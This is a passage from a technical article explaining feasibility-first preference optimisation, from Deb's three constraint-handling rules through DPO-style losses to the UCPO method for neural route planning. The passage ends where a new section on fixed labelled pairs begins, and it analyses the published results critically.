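# Feasibility-first preference optimisation: training policies to rank constraint-violating outputs below feasible ones

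## What does it mean to rank feasible outputs first?

Feasibility-first preference optimisation trains a model to respect constraints. The model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output, and a user runs it by sampling from those probabilities. During training, a program or a person marks which of two outputs for the same problem is better, and the training step makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. An output is *feasible* if it satisfies every stated constraint and *infeasible* otherwise. The method is called feasibility-first because a feasible output always ranks above an infeasible one, however good the infeasible one is in other respects. A quality measure, the *secondary reward*, is used to rank two outputs only when both are feasible.

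Researchers have applied this rule, strictly or loosely, to route planning, language models, control, driving and molecular design. Those working on language models usually call the two classes "safe" and "unsafe", and they use helpfulness as the secondary reward. Many of the papers never use the phrase "feasibility-first", so readers have to check how each one builds its preference pairs to see whether it follows the rule.

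### Four delivery tours

A van leaves a depot, visits every customer once and returns. Each customer accepts deliveries only within a time window, and shorter tours are better. Suppose a policy has produced four candidates. Tour A keeps every window and has length 100. Tour B also keeps every window but has length 120. Tour C is only 80 long and reaches a customer 5 minutes late. Tour D, at 70, is the shortest and runs 30 minutes late. Three rules rank them:

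1. A feasible tour beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible tours, the one with the better secondary reward (here, the shorter one) wins.
3. Of two infeasible tours, the one with the smaller violation wins.

A and B rank ahead of C and D because they are feasible. A ranks ahead of B because it is shorter, and C ranks ahead of D because 5 minutes is less than 30. The resulting order is A, B, C, D. Ranking by length alone would have given D, C, A, B, with B, the longest tour, last instead of second.

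The rule for two infeasible tours is an addition to the basic feasibility-first order, and methods differ on it. In *UCPO*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train route-planning networks on tours with time windows. They keep the other two rules exactly but rank late tours against each other by length plus a weighted violation. With a weight of 1 per minute, C scores 85 and D scores 100, so C still ranks ahead of D. A weight below 0.4 would put D ahead.

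Policies of this type build a tour one customer at a time. For simple constraints, such as not letting the van visit a customer twice, the program can set the probability of a forbidden next step to zero, which is called masking. Time windows are harder to mask because a stop that is on time now may make a later customer impossible to reach on time, and the program would have to look many steps ahead to find out. Fang and colleagues note that such look-ahead masks become computationally infeasible as the horizon grows. Some sampled tours will therefore be late, and training needs a way to compare them with the others.

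### Where the rules come from

The rules predate neural route planning and come from genetic algorithms, which search by keeping a population of candidate solutions and breeding new candidates from the better ones. A common way to choose the better ones is a tournament, which draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998; journal version 2000) built the three rules into that tournament. Deb credited the criteria to a 1992 personal communication from D. E. Goldberg. Powell and Skolnick had proposed a similar ranking in 1993, but theirs needed a penalty weight for each constraint.

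Deb dropped the weight. A weight puts violations and costs on one scale, but no comparison under the three rules uses both. He turned the rules into a single score, where lower is better. A feasible candidate scores its own cost, and an infeasible one scores the cost of the worst feasible candidate in the population plus the size of its own violation. The four tours score 100, 120, 125 and 150. Deb also argued, on practical grounds, that an engineer who finds that a design breaks a constraint will not bother to work out its cost, since nobody can build it.

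His experiments on a standard problem, the design of a welded beam, show what goes wrong with a badly chosen weight. With a weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design. With larger weights, all 50 runs found one, but the cost of the best design was in most cases more than 50% away from the optimum, because the first feasible design found took over the population. With the three rules and longer runs, all 50 runs came within 0.1% of the optimum.

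That last comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because Deb had also changed how the algorithm encodes a design, from strings of bits to real numbers. With the old encoding, the same rules never came within 50% of the best known cost. His two-variable problem, in which feasible points fill about 0.7% of the search space, is a cleaner test because he also ran Powell and Skolnick's method with the new encoding. With a weight of 1, that method found no feasible point in 11 of 50 runs, while the algorithm with the three rules found one every time.

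### The same tours with a price on lateness

The usual alternative is to penalise violations by scoring each tour as its length plus λ times the minutes late, and to prefer the tour with the lower score.

| Tour | Length | Minutes late | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C | 80 | 5 | 85 | 105 | 130 |
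| D | 70 | 30 | 100 | 220 | 370 |

At λ = 1, the late tour C comes first, and D, which is half an hour late, ties with A. At λ = 5, A comes first, but C still ranks between A and B. The feasibility-first order returns only at λ = 10.

Each pair of tours swaps order at its own value of λ. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call this value the critical penalty coefficient and define it as the difference in objective value divided by the difference in violation. C is 20 units shorter than A but 5 minutes late, so the two swap at λ = 4. C is 40 units shorter than B, so they swap at λ = 8. Any λ above 8 therefore reproduces the full order for these four tours. When λ is below 0.4, lateness does not affect the ranking.

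The threshold of 8 is specific to these four tours. The penalty has to exceed the length an infeasible tour can save, and a small violation can save a lot. If C were 1 minute late instead of 5, λ would have to exceed 40 for B to rank ahead of it; at 6 seconds late, λ would have to exceed 400. If violations can be arbitrarily small, no fixed penalty per minute is enough. A flat penalty for any lateness works better. Lengths here range from 70 to 120, so a flat penalty above 50 puts every late tour behind every punctual one, though ranking C ahead of D also requires a penalty per minute. To set the flat penalty, the designer has to know the range of possible lengths.

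Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out the corresponding condition for an agent that acts step by step and earns a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ at each step. Rewards one step further off count for less by a factor γ. In their set-up an agent that violates the constraint stays stuck and pays a cost $C$ at every step from then on, and an unsafe move leads to a violation within at most $H$ steps. The worst safe course earns $r_{\min}$ for ever. The best unsafe one earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays. For an optimal agent, safe actions always win if

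$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step must exceed about 0.11 when $H$ is 10 and about 1.73 when $H$ is 100. The penalty must be larger when the policy can collect reward for longer between a bad move and the violation it leads to.

So a finite penalty can be enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for exact optima in deterministic systems with bounded rewards, a sufficient penalty on failure always exists and every larger one also works. The paper adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that a very large one can lead to poor exploration or a numerically ill-conditioned problem. *ROSARL* (2023) addresses the same trade-off between unsafe behaviour and slower learning, and proposes a way to estimate the smallest sufficient penalty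 during training.

The three rules avoid the question because they don't need λ, which sets how much length a minute of lateness is worth. They rank tours in what mathematicians call a *lexicographic* order, after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. Each tour can be written as a pair, minutes late and then length, so that A is (0, 100), B is (0, 120), C is (5, 80) and D is (30, 70). The order compares lateness first and uses length only to break ties. The three rules follow because all feasible tours tie at zero minutes late.

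Always ranking infeasible candidates last, which Runarsson and Yao class as "overpenalization", may hinder a search. If the feasible region consists of disconnected parts, a search may have to pass through infeasible candidates to get from one part to another, and a strict ranking discourages this. When at least one of two candidates is infeasible, they instead compare the pair by objective value alone with a probability of 0.45. This beat the best published results on all but one of the benchmark problems they compared. They still wanted only feasible solutions at the end, and objected only to using the strict ranking to guide the search. Their objection is relevant to a policy that learns from its own samples, because it is also searching.

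### From an order to a training loss

Deb pointed out that his scheme depends on a population and on pairwise comparison, and that classical methods, which improve one point at a time, cannot use it. Gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, seems to have the same limitation, because it needs a smooth loss and a lexicographic order provides no gradient. Preference optimisation avoids this problem because its loss requires only a label for which of two outputs is preferred.

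The four tours yield six preference pairs. Both tours are feasible in one pair (A over B) and infeasible in another (C over D). The other four are *mixed pairs*, each with one feasible and one infeasible tour: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D.

The standard loss for such pairs comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO. They developed it for language models and human judgements, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. For routes, read $x$ as the list of customers and $y$ as the tour. The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns hidden scores into the probability that one output wins a comparison:

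$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Under a feasibility-first order, $r$ must represent the whole ranking, so A must score above C even though C is shorter. The model suits human judges, who sometimes disagree, but in a feasibility check the feasible tour always beats the infeasible one, and no finite difference in scores gives a probability of exactly 1.

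Next comes the goal of training. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high score without straying far from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy.

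This problem has an exact solution. Write out the KL term, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Hence $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

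If tours A, B, C and D score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each a quarter of the time, the optimal policy with β = 1 samples A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. Halving β cuts the share of late tours (C and D) from 12% to just under 2%. The share never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. An output that the reference policy never produces therefore stays at zero. To prove that any set of preferences fits this form, Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives every output a positive probability.

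Nobody can use $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z$ runs over every possible output. The trick in DPO is to solve the formula for the score instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the difference between two scores for the same $x$, and the $Z$ terms cancel. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask it to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Write $s(y)$ for the log-probability of an output under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of a pair, the loss is

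$$L = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big].$$

The quantity $u$ is the *implicit reward gap*. It measures how far training has moved the winner up relative to the loser, starting from the reference policy. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a strength of β times σ(−u). At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $u$ is 0 and the factor σ(−u) is one half. If the policy has moved the wrong way, to $u$ = −2, the factor rises to 0.88; at $u$ = 2 it has dropped to 0.12, and the pair has little effect on the update. (A margin, an amount subtracted from $u$ inside the loss, delays this drop.) Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, and at that setting $u$ = 2 means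 that the odds of winner against loser have grown by a factor of about 485 million. Spread over a pair of answers with a few hundred words each, this is a modest shift per word.

A feasibility-first version keeps this formula and changes only the labels. The loss therefore treats "A over B" and "A over D" the same way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, count this as a defect, because two tours whose rewards differ by 0.01 send the same signal as two that differ by 10. They give more weight to pairs with a larger gap. Their policies use masks that rule out infeasible solutions, so mixed pairs never arise. If mixed pairs did arise, measuring the reward gap between a late tour and a punctual one would again mean deciding how much a minute of lateness counts, a decision that plain labels avoid.

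### Losses without a reference policy

DPO measures everything from the reference policy, and for a language model that makes sense, since the starting model already writes good prose. A route-planning network often starts from random weights, and there is nothing worth staying close to. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, therefore begin from a different objective. They maximise the score plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, which is the DPO solution with a reference policy that treats all outputs alike. The same steps then lead to

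$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big),$$

a loss in log-probabilities alone. Their motive was a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. There the size of an update depends on how far a tour's reward lies from a baseline, and once all sampled tours are nearly equal in length the updates shrink towards nothing. A label does not shrink. It also stays the same if someone multiplies all rewards by a positive constant or shifts them. Pan and colleagues rank tours by the objective alone, without a separate rule for feasibility.

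Language-model researchers arrived at reference-free losses by a different route. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) noticed in *SimPO* that a policy can satisfy DPO's loss while still giving the losing answer a higher probability than the winning one. In the tours example, suppose the reference policy produces D 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. With the same scores as before and β = 1, the optimal policy samples D 19% of the time and C only 7%, although C has the higher score. In the *SimPO* experiments, the winner had the higher average log-probability per word in only about half of the training pairs after training.

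SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and adds a margin. Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities because they have more words, so a loss on totals pushes the model to inflate the probabilities of long answers. Averaging guards against this bias. Meng and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but these benchmarks test general answer quality, not obedience to a constraint. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the averaged score to tours and factory schedules, pairing the best sampled solution with worse ones. For a plain tour, averaging changes only the scale, since every tour of the same customers has the same number of steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, whose ranking term drops to zero once the winner's log-probability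 leads by a set amount, while a second term keeps raising the probability of a known good answer.

Leaving out the reference policy saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also warns that the model is then freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues found little drift in practice and attributed this partly to a small learning rate. Leaving out the reference policy does no harm to a network that starts from random weights. But Fang and colleagues mostly fine-tune networks that are already good at routing, and their loss also uses only log-probabilities, so no term keeps the network near its starting point.

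## How is the ranking built into a loss when outputs can be sampled and checked?

In route planning, nobody has to collect preference labels, because a program can measure each tour's length and check every arrival against its time window. Fang and colleagues' UCPO (Universal Constrained Preference Optimization) uses these checks to rank tours sampled from the policy. For each training instance, which is one map of customers with their time windows, the policy samples a batch of tours, 50 by default for 50 stops. A checker separates the feasible tours from the infeasible ones, and up to three losses computed from the sorted list provide the gradient step. The updated policy then samples new tours, so the preference pairs reflect its current mistakes.

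### Which tours meet in a pair

UCPO picks one tour as an anchor and compares it with each of the others, so 50 tours give 49 pairs out of a possible 1,225. The idea comes from Liao and colleagues' BOPO. For factory schedules, BOPO samples 255 solutions, adds one built by always taking the most probable next step, sorts all 256 and keeps 16 at even intervals down the list. It then pairs the best with each of the other 15. On the DMU scheduling benchmark, this gave schedules 13.3% longer on average than the best known. Pairing all solutions with one another, for the same total number of pairs, raised the gap to 14.1%. Keeping the top 16 instead of an even spread raised it to 15.6%, apparently because near-identical solutions make uninformative pairs. Masks kept every BOPO solution feasible, so the anchor was the best solution in the batch.

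UCPO must also handle infeasible tours. A tour $y$ has length $f(y)$, total lateness $v(y)$ and penalised length $P(y) = f(y) + \lambda v(y)$. Let $F$ be the set of feasible tours in the sample and $I$ the set of infeasible ones. The anchor is the shortest feasible tour, $y^\star$, or, if $F$ is empty, the infeasible tour with the lowest penalised length, $y^\circ$. The difference in log-probability between tours $a$ and $b$ is $\Delta(a,b) = \log\pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(b \mid x)$.

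If the sample contains both kinds of tour, the *mixed-pair loss* compares the best feasible tour with every infeasible one:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{y \in I} \log\sigma\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{f(y^\star)}\,\Delta(y^\star, y)\right).$$

If it contains at least two feasible tours, the *feasible-pair loss* compares the best of them with the rest:

$$L_{\text{feas}} = -\frac{1}{|F|-1}\sum_{y \in F,\; y \neq y^\star} \log\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(y)}{f(y^\star)}\,\Delta(y^\star, y)\right).$$

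If every tour is infeasible, only the *infeasible-pair loss* applies:

$$L_{\text{inf}} = -\frac{1}{|I|-1}\sum_{y \in I,\; y \neq y^\circ} \log\sigma\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{P(y^\circ)}\,\Delta(y^\circ, y)\right).$$

Fang and colleagues' training loss is the sum of whichever of three terms apply: the feasibility margin, primal refinement and dual exploration losses. Despite its name, the feasibility margin loss has no margin in the usual sense of a term subtracted inside the sigmoid.

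In the example of the four delivery tours, A is the anchor. The mixed-pair loss ranks A above C and D, and the feasible-pair loss ranks A above B. UCPO leaves out the pair C over D because the sample contains feasible tours. Every pair UCPO uses that includes a feasible tour follows the feasibility-first order, but the loss omits the mixed pairs B over C and B over D, so it never directly ranks B, which is punctual, above C, which is late.

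### How hard each pair pushes

The fraction inside each sigmoid is a scaling factor that UCPO also takes from BOPO. In BOPO, it is the loser's objective value divided by the winner's, so pairs that differ more in quality have a stronger effect on training. On DMU, with 512 solutions sampled per test problem, Liao and colleagues measured an average gap of 12.9% with the factor and 13.2% without it.

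UCPO also drops BOPO's division of each log-probability by the number of steps, which affects how long a pair contributes substantially to the gradient. Suppose the winner of a 50-stop pair is already 100 times as probable as the loser. With a factor of 1, UCPO's gradient weight has fallen to 0.01, while BOPO's sigmoid still gives 0.48.

The table below gives the factors for the four tours with λ = 1. The third column shows the strength of the push when the policy assigns both tours equal probability, which is half the factor. The last column divides that strength by the number of pairs in the same loss.

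| Pair | Factor | Push | Push after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (longer) | 120/100 = 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A over C (5 minutes late) | 85/100 = 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| A over D (30 minutes late) | 100/100 = 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The factor for mixed pairs falls below 1 whenever a late tour saves more length than λ adds as a penalty for its lateness. C is such a tour, which contradicts Fang and colleagues' statement that the factor exceeds 1. The late tours with the largest net saving therefore get the smallest weight, and in this example the policy learns to avoid C less strongly than B, whose only fault is its length. The direction is still correct, because the label ranks A above C, but the weight brings back the lateness penalty that the labels had removed. C's factor passes 1 at λ = 4 and overtakes B's at λ = 8, the critical penalties from the earlier comparison of penalised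 scores. Fang and colleagues' claim that λ no longer matters once feasible tours appear can't be quite right, because the mixed-pair factor contains λ.

It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Fang and colleagues observed that the mixed-pair factor was larger than the feasible-pair factor in most instances. That is plausible for time windows, because a van that falls behind often reaches several later customers late, and $v$ adds up all the delays. The averaging also helps near the end of training. If 49 of 50 tours are on time, the one late tour carries the whole mixed-pair loss, while each of the 48 longer on-time tours carries only 1/48 of the feasible-pair loss. A rare violation is then pushed down strongly even with a factor of 0.85.

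*APO2CS* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the quality difference in another way. It scales the difference to a number $g$ between 0 and 1, multiplies each pair's loss by $1+g$, and adds $\beta g$ inside the sigmoid. These changes work against each other, because the added term shrinks the gradient that the multiplier enlarges. When two tours are equally probable, the gradient for the largest difference ($g = 1$) is 8% stronger than for a near-tie if $\beta$ is 1, but less than half as strong if $\beta$ is 2. The method also compares five-step segments of tours to give the network feedback on individual decisions.

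On plain 100-stop tours, the full method came within 0.10% of the best known lengths, compared with 0.32% for BOPO and 29.5% for training on segments alone. Yang and colleagues tested only plain tours, vehicles with limited capacity and knapsack packing, where simple rules keep every output feasible. They did not compare their method with UCPO, and they leave broader constrained problems to future work. With time windows, the segment comparison could harm training, because a short early segment may make a later stop late.

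### What counts as a solved instance

Fang and colleagues test each policy on 10,000 instances. They sample as many tours as there are stops on each of eight rotated or mirrored copies of the map, which makes 400 tours for 50 stops and 800 for 100. If any of these tours is feasible, they count the instance as solved and keep the shortest feasible tour as the answer.

This rule is sensible for route planning, where checking a tour takes almost no compute and the planner can discard late ones. However, it is a poor guide to whether a single tour is feasible. If a share $p$ of tours is feasible and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one feasible tour among $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 400, that is 98.2%, so a policy that is late 99 times out of 100 would solve almost every instance. With 8 samples, it would solve fewer than 8%.

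*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports, for several networks, both the share of tours that are late and the share of instances on which every attempt fails. The two rates can differ widely. On medium-difficulty instances with 100 stops, one network produced late tours 50.2% of the time but failed on only 0.09% of instances, because it had 1,280 attempts at each. On hard instances with 50 stops, another network was late in 39.3% of its tours. If its eight attempts per instance had been independent, all eight would have failed on about 0.06% of instances, but they all failed on 35.3%. Failures evidently cluster on particular instances, so neither rate can be calculated from the other.

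Fang and colleagues report the infeasibility rate only per instance, not per sampled tour. Their fine-tuned POMO network, for example, finds no feasible tour for 1.32% of hard 50-stop instances. Even if the 400 samples for each instance are independent, the average share of sampled tours that are feasible could be anywhere from about 1% to about 99%.

### Results with time windows

The time-window instances are easy, medium or hard. Windows span 50–75% of the tour's estimated duration in easy instances and 10–20% in medium ones. For a hard instance, the generator draws a random order of the customers and places each window around the time a van following that order would arrive, so the windows nearly dictate the route. Two random points in a square are on average 0.52 side lengths apart, so 50 random legs add up to about 26. The best punctual tours average 25.6 on hard instances, compared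 with 7.3 on easy ones. On hard instances, therefore, the difficulty is finding a punctual tour at all, and a small gap in length is not impressive.

UCPO starts from networks that other researchers had already trained. POMO is a standard route-planning network. PIP adds a one-step look-ahead mask, which rules out a customer if going there next would make some other customer impossible to reach in time. PIP-D trains a second decoder to predict those masks. Bi, Ma and colleagues found that looking two steps ahead reduced PIP's failures on hard 100-stop instances from 16.3% to 12.9% but increased the running time from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

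Each cell below gives the percentage of instances the policy did not solve, followed by how much longer its solutions to the others were, on average, than those of LKH3, a conventional search program for routing.

| Policy | 50 stops, medium | 50 stops, hard | 100 stops, medium | 100 stops, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 3.77 / 5.07 | 35.25 / 2.38 | 0.12 / 10.89 | 100 / – |
| POMO, fine-tuned with UCPO | 0.08 / 1.86 | 1.32 / 0.55 | 0.01 / 5.89 | 100 / – |
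| POMO network, UCPO from scratch | 0.15 / 1.31 | 0.13 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 6.35 | 0.87 / 0.02 |
| PIP | 0.90 / 2.92 | 2.67 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 4.64 | 16.27 / 0.35 |
| PIP, fine-tuned with UCPO | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 2.27 | 5.01 / 0.07 |
| PIP-D | 0.65 / 3.30 | 3.07 / 0.31 | 0.03 / 5.60 | 6.48 / 0.29 |
| PIP-D, fine-tuned with UCPO | 0.05 / 1.23 | 1.07 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 3.08 | 2.99 / 0.00 |

Fine-tuning took 100 to 500 epochs, against 10,000 for the original training, and improved both feasibility and length in almost every case. The exception is the POMO network on hard 100-stop instances, which solved none of them before or after fine-tuning. Training the same network from scratch with UCPO reduced its failure rate to 0.87%. This is the most striking result in the paper, but it required training from scratch, which Fang and colleagues say takes significantly longer than the short fine-tuning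 emphasised in the abstract.

They do not explain why fine-tuning failed there, but the losses suggest a reason. When every sampled tour is late, only the infeasible-pair loss applies, and it ranks tours by length plus lateness. The POMO checkpoint had already been trained on nearly the same score. In the tables of Bi, Ma and colleagues, plain POMO fails on every instance, even the easy ones. The failure rates and average lengths that Fang and colleagues report for "POMO" are those of a version trained with a fixed penalty on lateness and on the number of late stops. Fine-tuning therefore added little to that network's earlier training. An untrained network may also sample more varied tours and so find an on-time one by chance.

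The comparison with the baselines may also be unfair. Their failure rates and average lengths for time windows are identical to those of Bi, Ma and colleagues, who gave these networks eight attempts per instance, always taking the most probable next step. If Fang and colleagues copied the figures, UCPO had 400 or 800 attempts compared with the baselines' 8.

*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling ten times instead of once reduced PIP's failures on hard 50-stop instances from 2.67% to 1.87%. The fine-tuned PIP network's failure rate is lower still, at 0.76%, so the gain probably comes partly from fine-tuning and partly from the extra attempts. A fair test would give both networks the same number of attempts.

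The strongest published result on the hard 50-stop instances uses a penalty for lateness instead of preferences. Bi, Cao and colleagues jointly train a network that drafts tours and a module that repairs them in up to 20 steps. Their method left 0.00% of instances unsolved, produced tours 0.005% longer than LKH3's, and took 52 seconds for all 10,000 instances. With 100 stops it left 0.02% unsolved, but on a different and apparently easier test set, where PIP fails on 7% of instances instead of 16%.

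### Draft limits and small fleets

In the draft-limit problem, a ship leaves port fully loaded and unloads a little at each stop. Some harbours are too shallow for a heavy ship, so they have to come late in the tour. On hard 100-stop instances, UCPO seems to buy feasibility with longer tours:

| Policy | Unsolved | Average length | Gap to LKH3 as Fang and colleagues print it |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 99.85% | 20.95 | 1.21% |
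| POMO, fine-tuned with UCPO | 18.84% | 21.40 | 3.38% |
| POMO network, UCPO from scratch | 0.01% | 22.37 | 8.06% |
| PIP | 20.66% | 22.30 | 7.73% |
| PIP, fine-tuned with UCPO | 0.04% | 22.40 | 8.22% |

Most of this apparent loss of solution quality comes from how the gap is calculated. POMO solved 15 of the 10,000 instances, with an average tour length of 20.95. The 1.21% gap compares that average with 20.70, LKH3's average over all 10,000. Bi, Ma and colleagues give a gap of 15.87% for the same network, which makes sense only if they compared each solved instance with LKH3's tour for that instance. LKH3's tours for the 15 instances that POMO solved must then average roughly 18, so these instances had short solutions.

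The same correction raises PIP's figure from 7.73% to 12.67%. The fine-tuned PIP network solved nearly every instance, so its 8.22% hardly changes. UCPO therefore probably shortened PIP's tours as well as making them feasible.

With several vehicles, each of limited capacity, the results are more mixed. Fine-tuning POMO reduced the share of unsolved 50-stop instances from 0.20% to 0.09%, and the average total length from 14.13 to 13.58. Training from scratch gave the shortest routes, at 13.50, but left 0.75% unsolved, more than POMO did, so a strict order in the labels does not by itself guarantee fewer violations. When Fang and colleagues also limited the fleet to the smallest number of vehicles that could carry the load, POMO failed on 3.26% of instances, the fine-tuned network on 0.98% and the one trained from scratch on 2.20%.

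### How sensitive is the method to its settings?

Fang and colleagues describe λ as UCPO's only hyperparameter and report that changing it has little effect. They fine-tuned POMO and PIP on 50-stop instances with λ at 0.5, 1 and 2. On medium instances, failure rates stayed below 0.1% for all three values. On hard instances, the failure rates were 1.42%, 1.32% and 1.77% for POMO, and 0.24%, 0.76% and 0.78% for PIP.

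They attribute these differences to randomness in training, but they also report standard deviations below 0.01% across four random seeds. If that applies to the failure rate, a rise from 0.24% to 0.78% is not noise. The three values also span a narrow range. In the example of the four delivery tours, C ranks ahead of D with all three, so no label would change.

The form of the scaling factor matters far more than λ. In an appendix, Fang and colleagues tried factors computed from lengths alone, and the fine-tuned POMO network's failure rate on hard instances rose from 1.32% to 100%. When they replaced the amount of lateness with a constant, the network failed on every medium instance too. They attribute this to the lack of a graded signal to steer the network away from violations.

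The choice of pairs also affects how often the policy fails. Pairing every tour with every other raised failures to 2.08% on medium instances and 7.67% on hard ones, from 0.08% and 1.32% with the standard method. Using the worst tour as the anchor and pushing the policy away from it raised them to 4.92% and 27.25%. Using a single pair per instance, the best feasible tour against the worst infeasible one, matched the standard method's failure rate on medium instances and slightly improved on it on hard ones, at 1.09%. But the tours were longer, with a gap of 3.08% instead of 1.86% on medium instances. One such pair seems to be enough for feasibility, with the other pairs mainly helping to shorten the tours.

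### Which losses do the work?

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned POMO with each combination of the three losses. The table gives the percentage of 50-stop instances left unsolved.

| Losses used | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-pair only | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| Feasible-pair only | 0.30 | 1.91 |
| Infeasible-pair only | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed-pair and feasible-pair | 0.21 | 1.94 |
| Mixed-pair and infeasible-pair | 0.14 | 1.53 |
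| Feasible-pair and infeasible-pair | 0.19 | 2.19 |
| All three | 0.08 | 1.32 |

Surprisingly, the feasible-pair loss in the second row does almost as well as the mixed-pair loss, even though it contains no late tours. Raising the probability of a good punctual tour lowers the total probability of all other tours, including late ones, and this seems to account for most of the reduction in failures when the network already finds punctual tours. Adding the mixed pairs to the other two losses still reduces failures from 2.19% to 1.32% on hard instances, and from 0.19% to 0.08% on medium ones.

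Fang and colleagues also tested the effect of the strict order itself. They dropped the feasibility label and ranked all tours by penalised length with λ = 1, so that a short, slightly late tour could beat a punctual one. Without the strict order, failures rose by a fraction of a percentage point, from 0.08% to 0.37% on medium instances and from 1.32% to 1.49% on hard ones.

When training starts from scratch, the infeasible-pair loss is essential. Without it, the network never solved an instance. With all three losses it failed on 0.08% of medium instances and 1.61% of hard ones. (The main results give 0.13% for hard instances, with the same gap in length, and Fang and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

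For fine-tuning, however, they describe the infeasible-pair loss as inactive because the network already produces enough feasible tours. Their ablation contradicts this. An inactive loss would have left the network's failure rates at 3.77% on medium instances and 35.25% on hard ones, but using this loss alone raised both to 100%. Adding it to the other two losses lowered the failure rate from 0.21% to 0.08% on medium instances and from 1.94% to 1.32% on hard ones.

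The appendix gives further evidence that the loss was not switched off. Ranking infeasible tours against each other by length alone, with the other two rules unchanged, again produced 100% failures on both medium and hard instances. Ranking them by lateness alone gave failure rates of 0.32% on medium instances and 1.18% on hard ones. If the loss had been switched off, neither change could have had any effect through it.

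The loss is probably active on the instances that the starting network can't solve, about a third of the hard ones by the eight-attempt count. On those, all 50 sampled tours may be late. If this loss were used alone, it would update the network only on such instances, and nothing would preserve the on-time tours that the network already finds on others. This would explain the collapse to 100%. It also means that the rule for ranking two infeasible tours, which the basic feasibility-first order leaves open, can determine whether fine-tuning works.

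## How is it done with a fixed set of labelled pairs?

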